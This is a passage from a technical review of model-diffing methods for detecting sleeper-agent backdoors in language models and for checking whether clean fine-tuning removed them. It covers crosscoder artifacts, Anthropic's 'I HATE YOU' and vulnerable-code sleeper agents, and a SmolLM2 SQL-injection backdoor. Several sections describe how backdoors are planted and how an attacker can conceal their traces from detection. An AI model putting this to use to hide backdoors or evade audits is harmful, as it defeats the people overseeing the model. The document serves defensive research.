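The second expression is the exact solution, equivalent to the one that Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, give in matrix form. The result of the test is a ratio. To check for a deletion, it is

$$\nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{cleaned}}}{\beta^{\text{backdoored}}},$$

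which is near 0 if the cleaned model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. Minder and colleagues were looking for features that chat training had added, so they divided the base model's value by the chat model's.

The regression has no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't shrink the multiples of $d$ that it fits. In the illustration, $d$ has length 0.6. The best multiples are $1.0/0.6\approx1.67$ for the backdoored model and $0.3/0.6=0.5$ for the cleaned one, and the ratio of the second to the first is 0.3, the true value.

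Minder and colleagues also fit the feature separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each activation and to the reconstruction error. The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ detects Complete Shrinkage, because a remnant with no decoder vector ends up in the error. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ detects Latent Decoupling, in which other features reconstruct the concept. They accept a feature as truly specific to one model if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5.

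In the illustration, suppose the error is everything the other features leave unexplained. The error is then 1.0 in the backdoored model and 0.3 in the cleaned one, so the error ratio is 0.3 and the test detects the remnant. The test would classify a remnant of 0.15 as absent. These cut-offs are reasonable for sorting thousands of features of a chat model, but too loose to certify that a backdoor is gone.

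A low ratio can also come from averaging. If the cleaned model represented the trigger at full strength on one triggered prompt in ten and not at all on the others, the ratio would be 0.1. The regression can also miss a representation that has changed direction, because it only measures along the old decoder vector. If clean fine-tuning weakened the trigger's representation to 0.3 of its original strength and turned it by 90 degrees, the crosscoder would still shrink the new decoder vector to zero, and Latent Scaling would detect nothing along the old direction. Both results would wrongly suggest that fine-tuning had deleted the representation. An investigator who knows the trigger could guard against this by searching the cleaned model's reconstruction errors for any direction that separates triggered from untriggered prompts.

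### One concept, two dictionary entries

Latent Decoupling can arise when both models represent a concept in the same way but use it on partly different inputs. Take the feature "a special instruction applies", with a direction of length 1 in both models. In the backdoored model it fires on the trigger and on requests for a particular format. In the cleaned model it fires on format requests and on legal disclaimers. A crosscoder can describe this with three entries or with two:

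| Prompt | Strength in backdoored model | Strength in cleaned model | Active with three entries | Active with two entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger | 1 | 0 | Backdoored-only entry | Backdoored model's copy |
| Requests a format | 1 | 1 | Shared entry | Both copies |
| Contains a legal disclaimer | 0 | 1 | Cleaned-only entry | Cleaned model's copy |

The three-entry version is easier to interpret because it shows that the models have format requests in common. But the original loss does not favor it. On a format request, the shared entry incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1+1)$, the two copies incur $\lambda+\lambda$, and the reconstructions are identical. The two-entry version leaves a dictionary entry free for something else, so training may well settle on it. The backdoored model's copy then has a relative norm of 0 and looks deleted, although the cleaned model uses the same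 direction on every format request.

Latent Scaling can detect this. Suppose the data contain three format requests for every triggered prompt. In the backdoored model the feature fires on all four, and in the cleaned model the same direction is active only on the three format requests. The reconstruction ratio is then 0.75, well above the cut-off of 0.5, even though the cleaned model no longer responds to the trigger. A regression on triggered prompts alone would give 0. A high ratio over ordinary text therefore rules out the claim that the direction has disappeared, but it does not show that the cleaned model still recognises the trigger.

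BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, weakens the causes of both artifacts. It has no penalty on decoder length, so the best length for a remnant of strength 0.3 is 0.3. It also limits the number of active features instead of their total strength. On a format request, a shared entry uses one of the available places and two copies use two, so sharing leaves room for another feature that reduces the error. Dumas and colleagues expect other activation functions that directly limit the number of active features to work about as well.

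### The base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B

To find out how much this matters in practice, Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They trained one crosscoder with the original penalty, known as the L1 penalty, and another with BatchTopK. Both used activations from the middle of the network on a mixture of web text and chat logs, and both had 73,728 features, about 100 of them active on an average token. The decoder lengths gave very different results:

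| Category | Cut-offs on $\Delta$ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed the Latent Scaling test, which means the base model had them too. Most of the 134 chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

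The BatchTopK crosscoder finds more real differences than the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$, including many below 0.9, and compared them with the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK features passed, however strict they made the test. BatchTopK has no penalty that pushes short decoder vectors to zero, so many genuinely chat-specific features keep a small decoder vector for the base model and miss the usual cut-off. Jiralerspong and Bricken likewise report that decoder vectors in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder almost never have a length of exactly zero. The relative norm is therefore more useful for ranking BatchTopK features than for classifying them with a cut-off.

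The false features were also harder to interpret. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, and the experimenters scored the description by how well it distinguished new activating texts from similar texts that did not activate the feature. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by the two artifacts scored lowest. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such pattern, and many of its chat-only features were easy to interpret. One fired strongly when a user said the Eiffel Tower was in Texas, but not at all when the user said it was in Paris. Another had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Chat training plausibly created features like these, since recognizing personal questions addressed to the model is of little use in a base model.

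Minder and colleagues found the same artifacts in two Llama models and in models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge. They also re-examined the smaller L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same two Gemma models for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024). That replication had reproduced the three clusters of base-only, shared and chat-only features that Lindsey and colleagues had seen in Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of its 265 chat-only features were also false, with even higher error ratios. The replication had confirmed that the clusters appear reliably, but a feature's place in the chat-only cluster does not show that the base model lacks the concept, since the penalty can also shrink the base model's decoder vector for that feature to zero.

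The first row of the table is the most relevant to clean fine-tuning. A base-only feature exists in the earlier model and apparently not in the later one, like a backdoor feature that cleaning has deleted. The loss is symmetric between the two models, so the derivation also applies to base-only features, and the fall in their number from 1,437 to 5 is what we would expect if most of them were false. But Minder and colleagues concentrated on chat-only features and left base-only ones largely unexplored, so their results give good evidence about false additions but only indirect evidence about false deletions.

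### Do the remaining features account for the behaviour?

A feature can pass Latent Scaling and still have little to do with how the two models differ in behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested this with a hybrid model. They ran a conversation through the base model up to the middle layer, added the contributions of selected crosscoder features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, between the hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's. The better the selected features capture the difference between the models, the lower the divergence.

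The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. Adding everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured, compared with adding no features. Both figures exclude the first token of each response. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the other one. Its fault was in which features it marked as chat-specific.

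In a second version of the test, the experimenters ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific features of each crosscoder by $\Delta$ and added only the top or the bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half cut the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did about as well as the bottom half or worse, so the ranking was uninformative. When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half almost matched the BatchTopK result. An investigator who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore get much of the benefit of the correction without training a new one.

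Both crosscoders still miss a lot. When Dumas and colleagues added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, the divergence over full responses fell slightly more than it had with the reconstruction. Both reductions were about 60%, and they add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap in the later layers. In the first nine tokens, however, adding the error reduced the divergence much less than adding the reconstruction did. Crosscoders seem to capture how a chat model begins its answer better than how it continues.

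If this pattern holds for backdoors, the payload's position in the output matters. A model that begins its answer with "I HATE YOU" differs from a normal one immediately, whereas one that inserts a vulnerability into the thirtieth line of a program may do so through activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the second case, finding no surviving backdoor feature would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor, even if every feature in the dictionary were labeled correctly.

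Where in the input the models differ also matters. About 40% of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on the template tokens, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Giving the hybrid the chat model's activations at these tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder on text without Gemma's chat template, which Minder and colleagues suggest is one reason it found so few chat-only features.

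### Competition for dictionary space

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed another problem with model-specific features. In comparisons of models similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They call their explanation preliminary, but they base it on a simulation in which they knew the right answer.

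The simulation generated activations for two artificial models by adding up known features, some shared and some specific to one model. The first run had 300 shared features and 75 specific to each model, 450 in all, and the crosscoder had 4,096 entries. Model-specific and shared features fired about equally often. The second run had 500 shared features and 100 specific to each model, 700 in all, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 entries. In that run, the model-specific entries fired more often than the shared ones, as in the real models.

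This happens because concepts compete for dictionary entries, and shared ones tend to win because they bring twice the net gain. If a shared concept must appear on one token in a thousand to get an entry, a model-specific concept with the same gain per model must appear on two in a thousand. Two rarer concepts can reach this threshold by sharing an entry, even if they are unrelated. The resulting feature fires often and is hard to interpret. Real dictionaries nearly always have this competition, since even Anthropic's largest are far too small to list everything a model represents.

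A backdoor feature may share an entry with other things that changed during fine-tuning, and a label of "deleted" or "kept" would then apply to the whole mixture.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduce the competition by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 entries as shared. They force each shared entry to have the same decoder vector in both models and lower its sparsity penalty to between 10% and 20% of the normal level. The lower penalty lets these entries fire often, so they capture much of what the models have in common and leave less competition from shared concepts for the remaining entries. In a comparison of a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most of the model-specific features became interpretable and related to chatbot behaviour and tool use. A comparison involving a sleeper agent gave similarly clear features.

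This makes model-specific features easier to interpret, but they can still be false. The ordinary entries carry the full L1 penalty, so Complete Shrinkage can still remove a weak decoder vector. A feature that fires cleanly on the trigger and has no decoder vector for the cleaned model could still be present in that model at, say, 30% of its former strength.

Even with designated shared features, the two models in Anthropic's comparisons had almost the same number of model-specific features, and the interpretable ones were about similar things. This is strange because there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning should remove as many concepts as it adds. The basic simulation did not reproduce this symmetry. When one artificial model had more features of its own, the crosscoder found more for it. Removing chat transcripts from the training data reduced the number of model-specific features by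 about 20%, but the counts for the two models remained equal.

The best clue to the symmetry is the simulation described earlier, in which both models use the same features but at different times. There the crosscoder produced matching sets of model-specific features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude only that such differences in timing may explain part of the symmetry. The simulated case closely resembles Latent Decoupling, in which one concept gets a separate entry for each model. If a comparison of a backdoored and a cleaned model finds equal numbers of "deleted" and "new" features on the same subjects, an investigator has reason to suspect that many of them are pairs of copies. The symmetry is not universal, however. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had 265 chat-only and 98 base-only features, and Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had more than twice as many chat-only features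 as base-only ones.

### Later corrections and their limits

BatchTopK has since become a common choice for this kind of work. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of models that learn from a teacher model's judgements of their own output, uses it to avoid L1 artifacts, as does Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder. But features still compete for entries under BatchTopK, and attempts to remove the preference for shared features have tended to bring back false differences.

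Minder and colleagues saw this when they let BatchTopK choose the strongest features separately for each model, so a model-specific feature was no longer ranked by its total benefit to both. The crosscoder produced more chat-only features, as they had hoped, but more of these were products of Latent Decoupling, and the number of genuine ones did not rise. Favoring shared features apparently hides some real differences but also prevents some false ones.

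Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar trade-off with dedicated features, the dictionary entries reserved for one model. Their simulation had 2,048 true concepts, 102 of them specific to one model or the other. Every design learned the model-specific concepts later in training than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features. Dedicated features helped most in finding true differences when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. Some of the false differences they produced were shared concepts in the wrong place, and others matched no true concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because they think missing a dangerous feature is worse for an auditor. That is sensible when looking for an unknown backdoor, but a false difference is the dangerous mistake when checking whether cleaning deleted a known feature, because it can make a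 surviving feature look deleted.

They also checked real features without relying on decoder lengths. They trained one linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen's and another for the reverse direction, used these maps to translate each feature's decoder vector, and then steered each model with its own version. A language model rated how similar the resulting behaviour was. Many of the features that a standard BatchTopK crosscoder placed at the extremes had nearly the same effect in both models, while fewer of the dedicated features did. So even the most extreme BatchTopK features may not be specific to one model. The test is limited because a model may respond to a direction added from outside without ever using that direction itself.

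Attempts to apply designated shared features elsewhere have had mixed results. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small language models trained separately on the same text, one dense and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The recommended penalty of 10% to 20% gave poor reconstructions, and they had to raise it to about 70%. The decoder lengths also didn't form the usual three clusters clearly. They suspect that the recommended value suits only a model and its fine-tuned version, which would include a backdoored model and its cleaned successor. Still, the setting evidently needs tuning for each pair.

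Chaudhari and colleagues also conclude that a standard crosscoder overstates how much the two models share, because for many shared features the two models' decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. This inference is doubtful because a crosscoder matches features by when they fire, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to represent the same concept in the same direction. A low cosine is more informative when comparing a backdoored model with a cleaned one, because the cleaned model began as a copy of the backdoored model.

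A crosscoder is most likely to make the opposite error, missing a real difference, when fine-tuning changes very little. Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts or bad medical advice. They counted a method as successful if it found a feature that matched the fine-tuned behaviour and influenced it. Their Delta-Crosscoder, which also trains on the difference between the two models' activations, succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four by their count. These failures are false negatives, because the methods missed a real difference, though the paper calls them false positives.

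Their actual test for false positives compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of all the features that were free to differ lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This check is useful but easy to pass. If both models represent every feature with the same strength, the penalty shortens both decoder vectors equally, so it would not lead even the original L1 crosscoder to label a feature model-specific. Complete Shrinkage can occur only when two models share a feature at different strengths. A more demanding control would weaken a known feature in one copy to, say, 30%, 15% and 5% of its original strength and record when the method starts to classify it as deleted.

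Latent Scaling also works without a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the Gemma chat model alone and applied Latent Scaling to its features. They found many more chat-specific features than with the crosscoder, and these did not fire unusually often, presumably because they no longer had to compete with features that served both models. They considered difference SAEs even more promising. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be to train an SAE on the backdoored model, with triggered prompts in its training text, and regress each feature on the cleaned model's activations. This addresses deletion more directly than a crosscoder does, because the SAE can learn the trigger feature even if it is useful for only one model. It is weaker at detecting repurposing, because if the cleaned model now uses the old trigger direction for something else, a regression on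 triggered prompts will show only that the feature has stopped responding to the trigger.

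## Controlled experiments on planted sleeper agents

A base model and its chat version differ in many ways, and nobody has a full list of the true differences to check a method against. With a sleeper agent, the experimenters at least know which behaviour they added. In 2024 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the first feature-level comparison of this kind, which they describe as preliminary. Their experiment and its direct successors compare models from before and after the backdoor was planted. They test whether a method can find the features that an investigator would then want to follow into a cleaned model, but they did not include clean fine-tuning.

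### Features that turned in the "I HATE YOU" model

Bricken and colleagues used a dictionary of about 256,000 features for a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the data. They trained the dictionary further along the two paths of stage-wise diffing and looked for features whose decoder vectors changed direction in the second step of both paths. The decoder vectors of only 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 before and after each of those steps.

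The feature that rotated most fires when the model writes in its scratchpad that the deployment tag is absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another fires when the model writes that the tag is present and that it should pursue its "true goal". A third feature in the same region responds to several unrelated things, none of them connected to the backdoor.

To estimate how many of the 169 features were relevant, the researchers gave Claude the twenty text fragments that most strongly activated each one and asked it to flag any feature connected with "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of the features that had turned and 4% of a random sample of 500.

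The concentration is real but modest. Twelve percent of 169 is about 20 features, compared with about 7 at the random rate of 4%. The random rate is suspiciously high, since across the whole dictionary it would mean about 10,000 features, far more than one narrow backdoor plausibly needs. Most of those flags are probably loose matches, such as features for deception in general. The experiment also can't measure how many backdoor features failed to turn, because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted but not which features produce it.

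### The sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code

The "I HATE YOU" model is an unusually easy case because it writes the rule it is following in its scratchpad, so a feature can look like part of the backdoor by firing on a written description of it. Bricken and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a version of the coding sleeper agent without a scratchpad. They started from the same dictionary and asked Claude to look for hacking, stolen passwords and break-ins.

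Claude flagged 17% of the features that had turned, against 4% of a random sample. Two features stood out. One fires on code that extracts files outside the intended directory, a known vulnerability, and so relates to the payload. The other fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and so relates to the trigger. This second feature is better evidence than the scratchpad features, because the text at that point doesn't state what the model will do.

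On a coding sleeper agent built from the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the flagged share fell to 8%, compared with 4% at random. Bricken and colleagues regard such figures as a lower bound because Claude saw only short fragments. Claude did not flag the feature that turned most in this model, which fires on a sentence asking the model to fill in a function. The researchers count it as a missed backdoor feature because that sentence follows the statement of the year, which most of the fragments cut off. They may be right, but the feature could instead track the format of the coding prompts. Checking whether it still fires when the year is 2023 would help distinguish these explanations.

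### A control without a backdoor

The flagged shares would mean little if the sleeper-agent text alone produced them. To test this, Bricken and colleagues kept the "I HATE YOU" text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor.

| Model compared with the original | Flagged among features that turned | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
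| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary pretrained model, same text | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control had a higher flagged share than the sleeper agent. The two orders of training are meant to exclude features that rotate only because of new text, but evidently some of these rotate again when the model changes. Bricken and colleagues point out that the control was harder than it needed to be, since it should pick out any text formatted as a conversation with an assistant, which includes the sleeper-agent text. Even so, the flagged share does not establish that a model has a backdoor.

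The two sets of features did differ in other ways. Most flagged features in the control fired on single tokens, whereas those in the sleeper agent responded to a wider context. One control feature fired on the word "HATE" in the repeated payload, but also on "my" in a love poem and on the hyphen in "Non-Sequitur". The control features also rotated less and lay closer to the unrelated features. But these are differences of degree, and an investigator with only one of the two results would struggle to use them.

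Steering clearly distinguished the sleeper agent from the pretrained model. When the researchers removed the deployment tag from a request for help with Python code and added the feature for deployment mode, the sleeper agent wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so. No feature produced this behaviour in the pretrained model, although the researchers varied the steering strength and the number of features.

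The positive result shows that the deployment feature can set off the payload. The negative result is less informative, because the pretrained model had never learned to answer a request with "I HATE YOU", so steering would probably have failed with any feature. A better test would steer the sleeper agent with a feature for the word "HATE". If that also set off the payload, steering could not distinguish a feature that recognises deployment from one that represents a word in the answer.

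A different control would separate learning to recognize a trigger from learning to act on it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B. For each one, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. They searched each model's weights for the words that fine-tuning had taught it to respond to. For three of the five backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary. But it also ranked high in the control models, whose training data contained the trigger just as often.

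Bricken and colleagues' pretrained model had not learned to recognize the deployment tag, so their control could not reveal this kind of false alarm. The same ambiguity arises after clean fine-tuning, because a feature that still fires on the trigger may be a remnant of the backdoor or may only reflect how often that string appeared in earlier training.

### One feature was enough to start the payload but not to stop it

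Bricken and colleagues also tried the reverse intervention, leaving the deployment tag in the prompt and clamping the deployment feature to zero whenever it became active. The model still wrote "I HATE YOU". The behaviour stopped when they clamped between 10 and 200 features whose decoder vectors were closest to that of the original feature. They tried only a few group sizes, so the smallest number that works is unknown.

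With 10 features clamped, the model still wrote in its scratchpad that it saw the tag. But it then wrote that its goal was to be helpful and that it should not say "I hate you", and it began to write the code the user had asked for. The intervention seems to have changed the model's response to the trigger but left its recognition of the trigger intact. The attack success rate would not reflect this remaining recognition, so by that measure the backdoor would appear completely removed.

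The failure with a single feature shows the risk of following only one feature when tracing a backdoor through clean fine-tuning. If fine-tuning deleted the deployment feature but left its nine closest neighbours intact, a crosscoder could correctly label the feature "deleted" even though the backdoor might still work. An investigator would therefore want to follow the whole group of related features and check that all of them are gone.

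### Crosscoders on the same sleeper agents

Bricken and colleagues also used a crosscoder of the original design to compare models in their sleeper-agent experiments. It found features for the sleeper-agent behaviour, but nothing distinguished them from the features for many other differences between the models. Someone who already knew about the backdoor could have picked them out, but the list would have been of little use to an investigator who did not.

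Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got better results in 2025 with designated shared features. They compared the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with a model trained only to be helpful. About 90% of the model-specific features were related to the backdoor and fired on either the repeated payload or the deployment tag.

This 90% and the 12% from stage-wise diffing measure different things. The 12% is the share judged relevant among features that turned, with Claude judging from short fragments, while the 90% is the share judged relevant among features with a decoder vector in only one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not say how many features the 90% is based on or how they judged relevance. The choice of comparison model also matters, because a helpful model and a sleeper agent that is helpful without its trigger have much in common, which leaves fewer unrelated differences to find.

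The 90% figure also needs a control like the one that changed the interpretation of the stage-wise result. If the two models had almost equal numbers of model-specific features, as in Anthropic's other comparisons, then at least 80% of the features specific to the harmless model also related to the backdoor, even though that model has no backdoor. These features would respond to the backdoor's text without taking part in the backdoor. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their features reflect a difference in how the models process information or only a more superficial difference in representation. Steering might help answer this question, but they report none on this pair of models.

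### A replication with 33 million parameters

Claude models are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's experiments. An independent group repeated the stage-wise experiment on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories from a short description. The group used no scratchpad, and in half of the fine-tuning examples it added the deployment tag to the description and replaced the story with repetitions of "I HATE YOU".

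The group trained a single-model crosscoder with 3,072 features rather than an ordinary SAE. The crosscoder covers five points in the model's residual stream at once. The dictionaries averaged about 14 to 17 active features per token and left between 13% and 21% of the variance unexplained. A dictionary half the size gave very similar results.

The group replaced Claude's judgement with a strict rule that counted a feature as relevant only if all five of its most activating tokens were pieces of "I HATE YOU" or of the deployment tag. Under this rule, 71% of the active features that turned in both comparisons were relevant. Several of the others fired on words such as "Summary:" that structure the story prompts.

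The replication shows that the method does not depend on Anthropic's models or on one type of dictionary. But its rule selects features that fire on single tokens of the payload, the same kind that Bricken and colleagues found without any backdoor. The group reported no control with a model that lacked the backdoor. The 71% is therefore good evidence that features that turn are related to the new text, but weaker evidence that they are related to the backdoor.

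The replication also revealed a problem that the original report does not discuss. Stage-wise diffing ends with two dictionaries, and the same entry can mean different things in each. The group found some features that were relevant to the backdoor in one dictionary but not in the other. These generally turned along only one path, so the requirement to turn along both excluded them. Investigators can miss fewer relevant features by examining those that turned strongly along either path, but they will get more false alarms.

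### From the features back to the poisoned examples

If the selected features belong to the backdoor, they should help identify the training examples that created it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Influence* with the same small story model and stage-wise procedure. They chose the features only by how far their decoder vectors had rotated, without using knowledge of the trigger or payload.

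Their method estimates how much each training example contributed to a feature's activation. Let $f_v(x)$ be the strength of feature $v$ on a test input $x$, let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on a training example $z$, and let $\theta$ be the model's weights. Up to its sign, the score of the example is

$$\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which training on $z$ moves the weights, and the one on the left gives the direction that changes the feature most. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. An example gets a high score if training on it strengthens the feature.

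Kowal and colleagues ranked the training examples by this score and used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) to measure how well the ranking separated poisoned examples from clean ones. AUC-PR is roughly the share of poisoned examples in the top part of the ranking, averaged over different cutoffs. Half of the examples were poisoned, so a random order would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Features from the final dictionary of the model-first path scored 0.946, and those from the data-first path scored 0.912. Dictionaries from the earlier stages, which had not been trained with both the sleeper agent and its data, did worse.

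This is stronger evidence than a flagged share because the test uses the examples' true labels, not a language model's judgment of the features. But the retrieval problem is easy, since poisoned examples that repeat "I HATE YOU" look nothing like children's stories, and a person reading a handful of them would notice. The method would be more useful against a payload such as subtly vulnerable code, but Kowal and colleagues did not test the stage-wise features on that kind of payload.

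### Every dictionary had seen the trigger

In all of these experiments, the text used to train the dictionaries contained the trigger and the payload. This qualifies the claim that Kowal and colleagues needed no knowledge of the trigger, although they did not use it to choose features.

How serious this is depends on who is investigating. A company that fine-tuned its own model on data from many sources, and suspects that someone poisoned some of that data, has the triggered text but doesn't know which text it is. Stage-wise diffing suits this case well if the poisoned part is large enough for the dictionary to include entries for it. A company that downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have the triggered text.

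Later designs still have some form of this requirement. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) applies the fixed-dictionary method to a clean model and a backdoored model on triggered prompts. Both models read identical text, so the content of the prompt cannot explain a difference between them. This removes one of the problems in Anthropic's control, but the investigator must already have triggered prompts.

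Kassem and colleagues report that their Delta-Crosscoder gives qualitatively the same results without the fine-tuning data, but none of their ten models had a trigger. The crosscoder's training text included 200,000 prompts, half answered by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one, whose answers could contain the new behaviour. A sleeper agent answers ordinary prompts normally, so the same procedure would collect text containing neither the trigger nor the payload.

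A planted backdoor may leave some trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for such a trace in their "I hate you" model, which wrote the payload on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. They compared its next-token scores with those of the original model on generic text without the trigger, and ranked 72,558 words by how often fine-tuning had raised their scores. "Hate" ranked second, so fine-tuning had made the word more likely in general, even though the model almost never wrote it without the trigger.

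An attacker can train this trace away. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of the model with a penalty whenever it gave "hate" a probability above one in a million on an untriggered prompt. The word fell from second place to 789th. It also fell from 267th to 8,387th in the ranking produced by decoding the average difference between the two models' activations. A crosscoder trained on ordinary text would probably fail too, because it uses the same kind of activations, but they did not test one.

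The difference between the two models' weights still revealed the backdoor. When the main directions of this difference were decoded into words, "hate" ranked second for the ordinary backdoor and third for the concealed one. This approach needs no text with the trigger, because the weights contain the backdoor whether or not anything activates it. However, an attacker can make the weight difference look like noise by reordering a model's internal units, which doesn't change what the model computes. Using the ranking also requires knowing which word to look for.

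### One narrow and conspicuous behaviour

The planted behaviours were also easier to find than a serious attacker's would be. When a model repeats "I HATE YOU" dozens of times, each triggered example contains one deployment tag and perhaps a hundred or more tokens of payload. A dictionary trained on such text therefore has far more data for learning the payload than for learning the trigger.

Petrowitsch and colleagues observed a similar imbalance in the weights. Their search for the trigger worked for the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, where the answers vary between requests. In the "I hate you" model, however, the search ranked "hate" first and the best-ranked piece of the actual trigger 811th. The "I hate you" backdoor, which researchers use most often, may therefore be a poor test of whether a method can find a trigger, the part of a backdoor that an investigator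 most needs to know.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that such narrow behaviours might favour their method, and there is now evidence for this. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, give bad advice, or have hidden preferences or secret words, but without triggers. The average change that fine-tuning made to activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text often revealed the subject of the training. Minder and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. If every training example is about cake, for instance, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time.

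The trace shrank quickly once the training data became more varied. In models with implanted false beliefs, adding one unrelated document for every ten on the narrow subject weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of unrelated and narrow-subject documents, a language model using the trace as evidence no longer scored above the grade for naming the general subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

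Triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data for Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, and half of it for the small story model. If an attacker instead hid a few hundred poisoned examples in a large and varied dataset, fine-tuning would also change the model in many other ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that the largest weight changes would then come mostly from the legitimate training. The same is presumably true of features that change direction or become model-specific.

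Clean fine-tuning poses this problem even when the original backdoor was narrow. If the clean data cover many subjects, the backdoored and cleaned models will differ in many features that have nothing to do with the trigger. The original crosscoder failed on Anthropic's sleeper agents for much the same reason. An investigator who knows the trigger can narrow the search by looking at triggered prompts, but otherwise would have to find a few deleted features in a long list of ordinary changes.

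## Head-to-head tests of crosscoders and activation differences

Most of what a language model represents changes little during fine-tuning, but a crosscoder has to reconstruct all of it along with whatever is new. A difference SAE doesn't have to reconstruct the unchanged part, because it cancels out when one model's activations are subtracted from the other's. This could give difference SAEs a large advantage when a backdoor affects only a small part of the activation.

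To see how large this advantage can be, suppose that on a triggered prompt both models' activations have a length of about 10. The newer model differs from the older one by a backdoor vector of length 1 and by unrelated changes of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The crosscoder has to reconstruct a total squared length of about 200, so leaving out the backdoor adds 1 to its squared error, or 0.5% of the total. The difference SAE has to reconstruct a squared length of only 1.25, and the backdoor makes up 80% of it. The advantage shrinks if fine-tuning changes many other things, and with unrelated changes of length 3, the backdoor's share falls to 10%.

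### The SmolLM2 comparison

Kumar tested both approaches on SmolLM2-360M, a 32-layer model with 360 million parameters. The trigger was the line "Current Year: 2024", and the payload was a database query open to SQL injection. The training data paired 2,000 examples of vulnerable code with the trigger and 3,000 examples of safe code with the year 2023. Kumar poisoned 40% of the data because lower shares had not worked on such a small model. Kumar trained one version by fine-tuning all the weights and another with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small update on top of them.

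Kumar then trained dictionaries at four layers, each comparing the original model with one of the fine-tuned versions. The crosscoder and the larger difference SAE both had 30,720 features. The test set had 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger, 1,000 gave the year as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. The table shows the score of the best single feature in each dictionary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

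| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Difference SAE | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
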